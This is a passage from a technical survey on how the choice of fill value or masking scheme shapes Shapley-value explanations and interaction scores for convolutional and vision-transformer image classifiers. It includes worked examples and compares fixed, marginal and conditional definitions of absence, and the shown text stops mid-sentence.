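# Masking baselines in Shapley explanations of image classifiers: fill values in convolutional networks and attention masking in vision transformers

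## Shapley values and the problem of removing part of an image

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. If it gives the correct breed the highest score for a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms, that score doesn't show which parts of the picture produced it. The score may come from the dog's snout or, undesirably, from the owner, if most training photographs of that breed included a person. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses such a photograph to illustrate the obvious test, which is to remove the owner from the picture, run the classifier again and measure how much the score changes, then do the same for parts of the dog.

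Removing one region at a time can make important regions look irrelevant. If the snout and the ears are each enough for the label, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to matter. The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging a region's effect on the score over every possible combination of the other regions. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the people who earned it. A Shapley explanation of an image gives one number per region, usually drawn as a heatmap.

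### The game

The players are regions of the image, which may be square patches, single pixels or superpixels (irregular groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour). A coalition S is the set of players that stay in the image. The value function v(S) gives the classifier's score for one chosen class when only the regions in S remain. This score is usually a probability or a logit, the raw number from which the network computes the probability. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that a machine learning model is not a coalitional game by default. The network is built to take a full input, so somebody has to define v(S) for an image with missing regions. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley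 explanation.

With N the set of all n players, the Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what i adds to the score of a coalition S that lacks it. The fraction is the share of all n! orders of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula is therefore equivalent to starting from an image with every region removed, restoring the regions one at a time in some order, recording how much the score changes when i is restored, and averaging that change over all orders.

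Suppose the photograph has only two regions, dog and owner, and the logit for the breed is 1 with both removed, 6 with only the dog, 2 with only the owner and 9 with both. The dog raises the logit by 5 if it is added first and by 7 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The owner raises it by 1 or 3, which gives a Shapley value of 2.

Later arguments rely on four properties of this average. Efficiency means that the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the full image minus the score with everything removed (here 6 + 2 = 9 − 1). Symmetry means that two players that add the same amount to every coalition have the same value. The null player property means that a player that never changes the score has the value 0. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to 0, as Czarnecki,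 Korniak and colleagues (2026) do in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*. There is no reason to expect v(∅) to be 0 for a classifier, because an image with everything removed is still an image, such as a black square, and the network returns scores for it.

An image with 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ coalitions, about 10⁵⁹, so researchers estimate Shapley values by sampling instead of computing the full sum. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, divide images into an 8×8 grid for some of their experiments and draw 100 random orders per image, which gives 6,400 changes in the score. Other estimators can need more samples. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to sampled coalitions, needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on vision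 transformers.

Nearly all of those samples are pictures with parts missing. The Shapley weights give every coalition size the same total weight, from none of the other players to all of them, so on average half the picture is missing. In roughly one sampled coalition in ten, more than nine-tenths of it is missing. The explanation of an ordinary photograph therefore depends mainly on how the network scores incomplete pictures, which are unlike the photographs people take.

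### Interactions between regions

In the two-region example the dog adds 5 to an empty picture and 7 to one that already contains the owner. The extra 2 is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. For players i and j and a coalition S containing neither,

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

and the interaction between i and j is an average of this difference over coalitions. A positive result means that the two regions do more together than apart. A negative one often points to redundancy, as with a snout and ears that are each sufficient.

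A single score per region can hide how the region's effect depends on what else is visible. Nagarajan and colleagues show a photograph of a stove with a fire in it. In one partly masked version, with enough of the stove visible for a logit of 9.00, adding the fire lowered the logit to 7.80. The fire's patches still received a total Shapley value of 3.60, because that value is an average over masked versions, and the fire raised the logit in those where the rest of the picture gave little evidence of a stove.

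Indices differ in how they weight coalitions. The Shapley interaction index gives each coalition size the same total weight, as the Shapley value does. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies it to pairs of one image patch and one word fragment and multiplies the result by one half. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates a pairwise index of the Banzhaf family for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. Czarnecki and colleagues sample random orders and multiply each four-term difference by a factor that shrinks as the coalition grows.

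Most coalitions contain about half the players, so the Banzhaf value puts little weight on nearly full or nearly empty pictures. For one patch among 64, about 95% of the weight falls on coalitions of 24 to 39 other patches. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect on single-region scores. They trained networks on dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog picture and to 30% of the cat pictures, then scored the marker's patches in cat pictures. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the mean Shapley value was 0.220 and the mean Banzhaf value 0.076, with the network, pictures and fill held constant. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the figures were 0.419 and 0.355. Two published explanations that use different indices may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the fill.

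### Pixel grids and patch tokens

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in its window, and the next layer does the same with the resulting grid of numbers. Every window needs a number at every position, and no number marks a pixel as missing, so, as Jain and colleagues put it, one cannot leave a hole in the image for the network to ignore. Windows that straddle the edge of a removed region also mix replacement pixels with real ones, so the replacement affects what the network computes about the remaining regions.

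*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) raises the further difficulty that the value replacing a missing feature must itself be a valid input. A black square could represent a removed region or a black cat, and the network receives no separate signal to distinguish them.

A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into patches. The usual design, which Covert and colleagues use, divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of 16×16-pixel patches, 196 in all. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The model puts one extra token, later used to predict the class, at the front of the sequence and adds a position code to every token. The self-attention layers that follow recompute each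 token as a weighted sum over all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' content.

Attention computes a weighted sum, which can have any number of terms. Each token also carries its own position encoding, so leaving out one patch does not change the positions of the others. The transformer can therefore run on a subset of the patches, for example through attention masking, which stops the other tokens from attending to the removed ones. It can also run on all 196 patches with the removed ones replaced by a fill value, but v(S) then depends on that value, as it does for a convolutional network.

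Whether the first option is available also depends on how the image is divided into players. Nagarajan and colleagues use a 7×7 grid for their natural photographs, so each player covers exactly four of ViT-B/16's patches. Their 8×8 grid has cells 28 pixels wide, whose borders cut through patches, so a transformer cannot remove exactly one cell by dropping whole tokens.

### What goes into the gap

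The content that replaces a removed region is the baseline, or fill value. The literature offers plenty of candidates. Jain and colleagues list black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region, and see no clear justification for any of them as a stand-in for absence. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) covers Gaussian and uniform noise as well as mean values. These are the usual fills:

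| Fill | What goes into the removed region | Does it depend on the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The lowest intensity in every colour channel | No |
| Dataset mean | One colour, averaged over the training images | No |
| Image mean | One colour, averaged over the image itself | Yes |
| Blur | The same region without its fine detail | Yes |
| Noise | Random values, Gaussian or uniform | No |
| Patches from other images | Pixels drawn from elsewhere in the dataset | No |
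| Inpainting | Content that a generative model produces to fit the kept regions | Yes, and on the coalition too |

Fills that depend on the image can carry information about the region they replace. The image mean, as usually defined, includes the removed pixels. Blur leaves more information behind. *Mask What Matters* (2026) notes that blurring preserves the region's coarse colour and lighting. That paper is not about Shapley values and uses these fills to reduce errors in models that describe images.

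To fill removed regions with patches from other images or by inpainting, researchers usually draw several replacements, run the network on each and take the mean score as v(S). Chen and colleagues distinguish marginal draws, which ignore the kept features, from conditional draws, which take them into account. Inpainting is an attempt at conditional draws for images. Czarnecki and colleagues instead average the replacement images themselves. To explain a photograph of a brown bear, they cut it into 247 regions and replace removed regions with the average of 50 randomly selected images. This average is a single fill, probably close to a mean colour.

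### Two meanings of zero

Much of the literature simply reports a "zero" baseline, and the word is ambiguous. Before an image reaches the network, software normally rescales its pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation in each colour channel. For ResNet-50 the documentation of the software library PyTorch gives a red-channel mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, figures that come from ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train the network. A red value x therefore becomes

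$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-0.485}{0.229}$$

Setting a pixel's red value to zero before normalisation gives the network −2.12. Setting it to zero after normalisation gives the network 0, which corresponds to x = 0.485, the dataset's mean for red. When all three channels are set to zero, the removed region is black if this is done before normalisation and a slightly warm grey, about (124, 116, 104) on a scale of 0 to 255, if it is done after. Two papers that report a zero baseline can therefore have used different fill colours.

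*Adapters Strike Back* (2024) describes a common alternative normalisation that uses 0.5 for every mean and every standard deviation. With this normalisation, zero is exactly mid-grey, whatever the average colour of the dataset.

Published descriptions do not always make clear whether zeros are inserted before or after normalisation. Zhu and colleagues specify that a baseline of 0 is an all-black image when discussing Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, and object that this baseline would make explanations insensitive to black cars. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which presents an image Shapley method, describes replacing pixels with "zeros or dataset means". These are different fills only if the zeros are inserted before normalisation, because a zero inserted afterwards is the dataset mean.

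The ambiguity also affects the usual argument for zero. The 2017 paper on gradient-based attribution observes that a network outputs exactly zero for every class on an all-zero input if it has no additive bias terms and its nonlinearities pass through the origin. Real networks often come close to this. But the network's input is the normalised image, so the argument supports filling with the mean colour, not black. It also covers only a completely blank image. Jain and colleagues object that zero is again an arbitrary choice once part of the image remains or the network has bias terms.

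Chen and colleagues give a small example of the same problem outside images. They use a zero baseline to explain a linear model's prediction for a man, where one of the features is gender. The gender feature's Shapley value is 0 if male is encoded as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model that encodes male as 1. Normalising pixels also changes their encoding, so it can affect Shapley values computed with a zero baseline in the same way.

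### Fixed fills in current work

This has been known for years, but a single fixed fill is still standard. In experiments on ImageNet photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues replace removed patches with the ImageNet mean colour and specify that they do so before normalisation, which readers need to know. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses connected shapes in the image as players and fills absent ones with a constant mid-grey.

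One reason to use a fixed baseline is that it takes only one model run per coalition, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes for tabular data. Averaging over 50 replacements for each of 6,400 sampled coalitions would take 320,000 runs for a single image.

Another argument for fixed fills is clarity. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) sets removed parts of CT scans to −1024 Hounsfield units, the value for air. It acknowledges that the resulting scans may be unlike any the network saw in training, but argues that explicit removal makes the Shapley values easy to interpret. That seems fair for CT scans, since air surrounds the body. Ordinary photographs have no such natural background value, and Jain and colleagues found that networks can react to the fill itself, an effect they call missingness bias.

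Researchers also use fill values with models that could work without them. *Seeing Through Distractions* and *MorphoSHAP* both include ViT-B/16 in their experiments and give it the same painted-over images as the convolutional networks.

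## How a fill value changes Shapley values and interactions

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the name Baseline Shapley for Shapley values computed with a fixed fill, and write the value function as

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

Here f is the class score of an image that takes the regions in S from the photograph x and the rest from the baseline image x′, for example a black square of the same size. All 2ⁿ coalition scores depend on the fill except v(N), the score of the untouched photograph. People often justify Shapley values with a theorem that no other way of dividing the score has the same desirable properties, but the theorem doesn't determine which v to use.

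### The total to be shared out

By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is now

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

The explanation therefore accounts for the difference between the image and the baseline. Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021), in *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*, describe a case where a zero baseline makes no sense. Their network diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from clinical data and the shape of the hippocampus, a brain structure, stored as 1,024 points in space. A zero baseline moves each removed point to the origin, so the Shapley values would explain how the patient differs from someone whose hippocampus has collapsed to a single point. They instead move removed points to a hull that contains all the shapes in the dataset.

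In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) study small networks that make yes/no predictions from tabular data. They search for a baseline that the network scores at exactly 0.5, the decision threshold, so that the Shapley values add up to the prediction's distance from that threshold. If the network gives a credit card client a 0.8 probability of default, the values add up to 0.3. With a baseline that scores 0.1, they would add up to 0.7. An image classifier with a thousand classes has no such threshold. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) note in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that its outputs add up to one, so no baseline can score zero for every class, although with that many classes most baselines will score close to zero for nearly all of them.

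The class probability can be near zero for two blank images whose log-odds differ widely. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) gives the usual value function as log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the class. This function is −5.3 for a blank image with P = 0.5% and −11.5 for one with P = 0.001%. For a photograph with P = 99%, the Shapley values therefore sum to 9.9 with the first blank as the baseline and 16.1 with the second.

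The blank image's score has little effect on any single region, though. It enters each region's Shapley value once, with weight 1/n, so raising v(∅) by c while keeping every other coalition's score fixed lowers every Shapley value by c/n. With 196 patches, the gap of 6.2 between those two blanks changes every patch's Shapley value by the same amount, about 0.03. If changing the fill visibly rearranges a heatmap, the cause must be the changed scores of partly filled images.

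### Regions that match the fill

Suppose a region i already looks exactly like the fill. Keeping it and removing it produce the same image, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S. Every difference in the Shapley formula is then zero, and so is the region's score. Its interactions vanish too, which is easiest to see after regrouping the four terms:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]=0-0$$

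This argument holds for any network. If an image shows a black cat on a pale sofa and the fill is black, any uniformly black patch gets a score of zero, even if the network relies heavily on the cat's outline. The whole total goes to the other patches, such as those with the eyes or those where fur meets sofa.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same thing for Integrated Gradients rather than the Shapley value. With a black baseline, the explanation of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale, because Integrated Gradients explicitly multiplies each pixel's score by x − x′, the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. In the article's medical example, a patient with a blood sugar level of 0 would be dead, but a zero baseline gives that level no importance.

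Changing the fill colour only changes which regions receive too little importance. Chen and colleagues point out that a mean fill biases regions that resemble the mean towards low importance. Blur has a similar problem with smooth regions, because blurring hardly changes them. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* uses the value of air as its fill, which avoids adding spurious dense tissue to a CT scan. However, a region consisting entirely of that value scores zero, even if the network uses it to locate the edge of the body.

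Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) observe in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* that zero fill has no effect in the background of MNIST images, which show handwritten digits in white on black. But some of the background carries information. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the strokes it lacks on the left, and the black pixels there can never receive credit under zero fill.

This behaviour is defensible if black means "nothing here", because a black region was then absent to begin with and shouldn't get any credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* attributes this view to the original Integrated Gradients authors. The argument is good for the blank part of a scanned page but poor for a photograph, where black pixels usually show something black. The null player property doesn't help to decide which case applies because, as Chen and colleagues stress, the Shapley axioms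 hold for the game and not necessarily for the model. A feature that the model never uses is a null player under any fixed baseline, but a region can also be a null player in the game while the network depends on it.

### Partly filled pictures

In a linear model, the baseline only sets the value each feature is compared with. If the score is β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and feature i has baseline value x′ᵢ, its Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), because adding the feature changes the score by that amount whichever other features are present. The features therefore don't interact, whatever the baseline. Image networks aren't linear, so the fill in the other masked regions also affects how much revealing a region changes the score.

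Schut and colleagues give a recent example. They explained ResNet-50's score for a photograph of a toucan with five baselines: black, white, zeros after normalisation, noise and a blurred copy of the photograph. Each baseline image on its own had a probability below 0.5% for toucan, so the totals were practically the same. The maps still looked different. Some of that must come from matching, since the photograph contains a black region and a nearly white one, and a single image says nothing about how large the differences usually are. But it does rule out the total as the explanation. (Their method approximates Baseline Shapley by changing pixels in large groups, which makes it affordable at the level of single pixels.)

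Sumiyasu and colleagues describe the cause in convolutional networks, where a fill removes information but may also "inject a new feature". *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural operators (networks trained to solve physical equations), gives a clear example in one of its test problems, fluid flowing through porous rock. Setting a cell's permeability to zero turns the cell into a plug that the fluid has to flow around, rather than removing it. In the heat equation, by contrast, zero just means no heat. A black square in a photograph can act more like the plug, adding four sharp edges that weren't in the scene.

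To separate what the fill adds from what the missing content takes away, write the game as a sum:

$$v_{\text{fill}}(S)=v_{\text{ref}}(S)+h(S)$$

The reference game v_ref gives the score that coalition S would have without any effect of the fill itself, and h is that effect. Shapley values and interactions are both linear in the game, so

$$\phi_i(v_{\text{fill}})=\phi_i(v_{\text{ref}})+\phi_i(h)$$

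and likewise for every pair. The explanation that the user sees is the reference explanation plus an explanation of the fill.

The unmasked photograph contains no fill, so h(N) = 0 as long as both games use the same model. By efficiency, the Shapley values of h therefore add up to −h(∅). Each class has its own h. If black squares raise the score for "television", h(∅) is positive for that class and the regions together get too little credit for it. If black squares lower a class's score, the regions together get too much credit.

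### A fill effect that depends only on the count

One kind of fill effect is fairly harmless. Suppose h depends only on how many regions remain and not on which ones, and write h(k) for its value when k of the n regions remain. *BSED* (2023), a method for explaining object detectors with a black baseline, groups the Shapley sum by the number of pixels kept, and the same grouping works here. Each size k from 0 to n − 1 has a total weight of 1/n, and adding region i to any coalition of that size changes h by the same amount. Hence

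$$\phi_i(h)=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\bigl[h(k+1)-h(k)\bigr]=\frac{h(n)-h(0)}{n}$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. Every region gets the same share, so the ranking survives.

The signs of the Shapley values may change. If a completely filled picture scores 3.2 logits higher than it does in the reference game, the Shapley value of each of the 64 regions falls by 0.05. A region whose reference value was 0.03 then has a value of −0.02 and changes colour on a typical two-colour heatmap.

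Interactions are more exposed. For a coalition S with k members, the four-term difference becomes

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=h(k+2)-2h(k+1)+h(k)$$

which measures how sharply h bends at that point. The Shapley interaction index gives each size from 0 to n − 2 the weight 1/(n − 1), and again most terms cancel:

$$I_{ij}(h)=\frac{\bigl[h(n)-h(n-1)\bigr]-\bigl[h(1)-h(0)\bigr]}{n-1}$$

This is the same for every pair of regions, including pairs at opposite corners of the image. It is zero if h is a straight line.

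Suppose there are 64 regions and h is a parabola that is zero for the empty and the full picture and lowers the score by 3 logits when half the regions are gone. The Shapley values don't change, but every pair gains a spurious interaction of about +0.006. This is tiny for one pair, but it adds up to almost 12 logits over all 2,016 pairs. The ranking of the pairs is still correct, but counts of redundant and reinforcing pairs could be wrong, since every weakly redundant pair moves towards or past zero.

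A real fill effect is unlikely to depend on the count alone, since a black square matters more against a white wall than in a shadow. But any h can be split into a count-only part, which is its average over all coalitions of each size, and a remainder r. The count-only part gives every region an equal share, so only r can change the ranking. Only one coalition has no regions and only one has all of them, so r is zero for both. The Shapley values of r therefore add up to zero, which means r moves credit from some regions to others.

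Plotting a network's average score against the number of masked patches can reveal the part of a fill's effect that depends only on that number, but this part can't change the ranking of patches in a heatmap. To show that a fill produces a wrong ranking, an experiment has to compare coalitions of the same size.

The result also holds only on the scale where h was added. If a fill's effect on the logit depends only on the count, its effect on the probability also depends on the starting probability. For example, a fill that lowers the logit by 2 reduces a probability of 50% to 12%, but reduces one of 99.8% by less than two percentage points.

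### Two patches worked through

A picture with two patches can show both kinds of effect. Patch A contains a dog's ear, and patch B contains a piece of wall. In the reference game, the logit for "dog" is 7 if the ear is visible and 1 if it isn't, whether or not the wall is visible. The first row of the table gives the four scores for this game, and the other two rows add a fill effect.

| Game | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Ear (A) | Wall (B) | Interaction |
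|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A lone filled square costs 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Filling the wall beside the visible ear costs 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the second row, a single filled square stands out against the real patch next to it and lowers the logit by 2. When both patches are filled, the picture is uniform and nothing stands out. The ear now adds 4 when the wall is filled and 8 when the wall is visible, so its average is still 6. The wall adds −2 when the ear is filled and 2 when the ear is visible, so its average is 0. The interaction is 7 − 5 − (−1) + 1 = 4. The heatmap shows only the averages, so it gives no sign of a problem, but anyone looking at the interaction would conclude that the network combines ear and wall to recognise a dog.

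Singhvi and colleagues found an effect of this kind in a small photograph of a skunk from the CIFAR-100 dataset. Filling either of two pixels alone changed the prediction from skunk to mouse, and filling both changed it back. They suspect that a single black pixel in the fur looks like an eye. The model was a vision transformer, but it received filled pixels, so its architecture did not prevent the effect. This is only one picture, and they report that zero fill and mean fill gave similar results across their experiments.

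In the third row, the fill lowers the score only when it covers the wall next to a visible ear, perhaps because the edge of the filled square cuts off the ear's outline. This effect depends on which patch is missing, so the count-only result doesn't apply. The ear adds 3 to the empty picture and 6 to the one with the wall, an average of 4.5. The wall adds 0 to the empty picture and 3 to the one with the ear, an average of 1.5. The interaction is 7 − 4 − 1 + 1 = 3. The total is still 6 because the full and empty pictures score the same as before, but a quarter of it now goes to the wall, which the reference game treats as irrelevant.

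A standard identity explains why the heatmap hides the fill's effect in one case and is wrong in the other. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) expresses a Shapley value as a player's main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. A patch's main effect is what it adds to the empty picture. If any lone filled square lowers the score by 2, the main effects are 4 for the ear and −2 for the wall. The interaction is 4, and adding half of it to each patch gives the original values of 6 and 0. If the fill lowers the score only when it covers the wall beside the ear, and does so by 3, the main effects are 3 and 0. The interaction is then 3, and adding half of it to each gives 4.5 and 1.5. The wall gets 1.5 only because the formula splits the interaction evenly, regardless of which patch's fill caused it.

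Switching from logits to probabilities removes the protection in the second row. If the logits are log-odds, the four probabilities are 0.731, 0.993, 0.269 and 0.999. The ear's Shapley value is then 0.50, compared with 0.27 in the reference game. The wall's is −0.23, compared with 0, so the wall now looks like strong evidence against a dog.

### The need for a reference game

All of these corrections require v_ref, which nobody can observe directly. The example assumes that the wall is irrelevant. Suppose instead that the network uses the wall, perhaps because it has learned that dogs appear indoors, and that losing the wall's information lowers the score by 3 logits when the ear is visible. The four measured scores would still be 1, 4, 1 and 7, but they would now be the reference game, so h would be zero everywhere and 1.5 would be the correct Shapley value for the wall.

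Comparing two fills also doesn't show whether one or both of them distort the result. Subtracting the grey-fill scores from the black-fill scores gives an exact difference for every coalition, but the Shapley values of that difference only measure the gap between the two heatmaps. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives an example on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The Shapley values fell mainly on the background with zero baselines and mainly on the objects with learned baselines. The second map looks more sensible to a person, but we should expect something like the first if the network relies on backgrounds.

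*OperatorSHAP* concludes, for its own field, that different baselines correspond to different questions, that the resulting maps need not correlate, and that researchers should therefore report the baseline with the map. Calling one of those maps distorted also requires deciding what score an image with a missing region should get.

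## What it means for a region to be absent

A value function v for images with missing regions should meet two conditions. With every region present, it must return the network's ordinary score. And if two images are identical in S, the set of regions that are present, they must have the same v(S), because their other regions are supposed to be missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call a function that meets both conditions a subset extension of the model. Blurring the missing regions violates the second condition, since a blurred region still depends on the pixels it replaces. Many functions meet both conditions, and researchers mostly debate three of them.

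### Fixed, marginal and conditional definitions

The fixed baseline, the value function behind Baseline Shapley, compares the photograph with a single reference image. Sundararajan and Najmi defend this definition. They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a set of conditions on the model rather than the game. One of these, Dummy, requires that a feature the model never uses gets no credit. They also find it useful to be able to choose the baseline. If a bank has refused someone a loan, the baseline can copy the applicant's age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. A radiologist could in principle use a patient's earlier scan as the baseline to explain what has changed since. The best objection is that most photographs have no such counterpart. Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist.

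The marginal average takes the removed regions from a random image X in the dataset, regardless of what is visible, and averages the score over many such draws:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\bigl[f(x_S;\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Averaging the network's output over fills taken from every image in the dataset gives the same Shapley values as using each image as a fixed baseline and averaging the heatmaps, because Shapley values are linear in the game. A black patch therefore doesn't automatically lose all its credit, as it would with a black baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is the right definition of absence. The main objection is that it creates images unlike anything in the network's training data, such as a dog's ear surrounded by pieces of a bus.

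The conditional average only uses replacements that fit the visible regions, in the proportions in which they occur:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional average is the best guess at the full image's score for someone who sees only the regions in S. *Explaining by Removing* derives it from the laws of probability. Suppose half the photographs containing a particular snout also show an owner, and the network gives the breed a probability of 0.9 with an owner and 0.5 without. For v(S) to be the breed's probability given the snout alone, it must be 0.7. The paper proves that, for a given distribution of images, no other subset extension is consistent with these laws. A black fill is consistent with them only for a distribution in which the removed regions are always black. The best objection to the conditional average is that it can credit a region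 that the network never uses.

The definitions agree in special cases. If the regions are statistically independent, the visible ones carry no information about the rest, so the conditional and marginal averages are equal. If the model is also linear, both averages equal the score with a dataset-mean fill. This partly justifies mean fill as an approximation that needs little computation, but neither assumption holds in image classification, and *Explaining by Removing* concedes that the two rarely hold together.

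### A copied feature

A model with two inputs is enough to show the disagreement. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model never reads x₂. In the data, x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and both have mean zero. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 4, the three definitions give:

| Definition | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
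| Fixed baseline of zero | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal average | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional average | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The methods differ only in v(x₂), the value when x₂ is kept and x₁ is removed. A zero baseline sets x₁ to zero, and the marginal average uses random values of x₁ that average to zero, so both give v(x₂) = 0. The conditional average gives v(x₂) = 4, because x₁ is 4 whenever x₂ is 4. With the conditional average, whichever feature is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

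The interaction of −4 is also odd, because a linear model has no interactions between its inputs. It comes from redundancy in the data. The model g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives the same outputs as f on these data, so the conditional average explains both models identically. With a zero baseline, x₁ and x₂ get attributions of 4 and 0 for f, but 2 and 2 for g.

Janzing and colleagues use a version of this example in which both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input of 1, the unused feature gets 0.25 of a total of 0.5, which they consider a decisive flaw.

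The example also shows that a gap between a fill and the conditional average isn't necessarily missingness bias. If the conditional average is the reference game v_ref, then the effect h of zero fill is −4 when only x₂ is kept, even though the zero introduces no spurious feature and the model handles it correctly. The gap exists because the conditional average uses x₂ to estimate x₁ and the model doesn't.

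### Neighbouring patches

A patch in a photograph often has near copies, though rarely an exact one. The patch grid cuts across objects, so adjacent patches often contain the same fur or sky, and an edge in one usually continues in the next.

The split remains close to equal when the copy is imperfect. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the expected value of x₁ given x₂ = 4 is 3.6. The feature the model uses then gets 2.2, the one it does not use gets 1.8, and the interaction is −3.6. With more copies, each gets less credit. If ten patches were exact copies and the network used only one, each would get a tenth.

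A conditional heatmap can therefore spread the credit for a small detail over its surroundings. That may be acceptable to a user who wants to know roughly where the evidence is, but it's a problem for someone checking whether the network uses the dog or the cushion beside it. Interactions are even harder to interpret. Two neighbouring patches may have a negative interaction because the network needs only one of them, or because each predicts the other in the data, and the interaction value doesn't distinguish these cases.

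The conditional average can credit regions whose pixels already match the fill value, such as the empty left side of a handwritten 3. Seeing that this side is empty makes an 8 less likely, which raises the expected score for 3.

### The dispute over realistic inputs

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the most forceful case for the conditional average. The data manifold is the small part of the space of possible inputs where realistic examples lie. Most combinations of pixel values, for instance, look like noise. The paper calls the marginal average "off-manifold" because it mixes pieces of different examples, and the same objection applies to a photograph with black squares. Neural networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs, and Frye and colleagues argue that this makes the resulting Shapley values an uncontrolled experiment.

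Their clearest test uses synthetic data with a known answer. Each normal example consists of 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which make up 1% of the data, the first five readings are centred on the opposite value. A detector separated outliers from normal examples perfectly, so an explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the five highest Shapley values. The marginal average failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional average failed far less often.

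Mixing readings from an example near 0 with readings from an example near 1 creates a new outlier, which the detector reports even when none of the original outlier's five unusual readings is present. An outlier detector is close to the worst case for this problem because it is designed to flag readings that don't fit together. This detector was also a forest of decision trees, so its error rates don't carry over to image classifiers.

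Frye and colleagues also tested a fully connected network on handwritten digits. With marginal replacements, most of the credit came from coalitions containing nearly all the pixels, where little had been replaced. With the conditional average, credit came from much smaller coalitions, and the heatmaps clearly showed the pen strokes and important blank areas. The difference in coalition size supports the claim that the network extracted little information from heavily mixed digits. The clearer heatmaps are weaker evidence, because the conditional average shares credit among correlated pixels and would tend to produce recognisable shapes anyway.

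Janzing and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe the program. They distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the numbers that someone feeds to the algorithm. In the world, ears and snouts occur together because dogs have both. Inside the computer, the numbers are simply causes of the output, and changing some of them leaves the others alone. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a value by hand instead of observing it,

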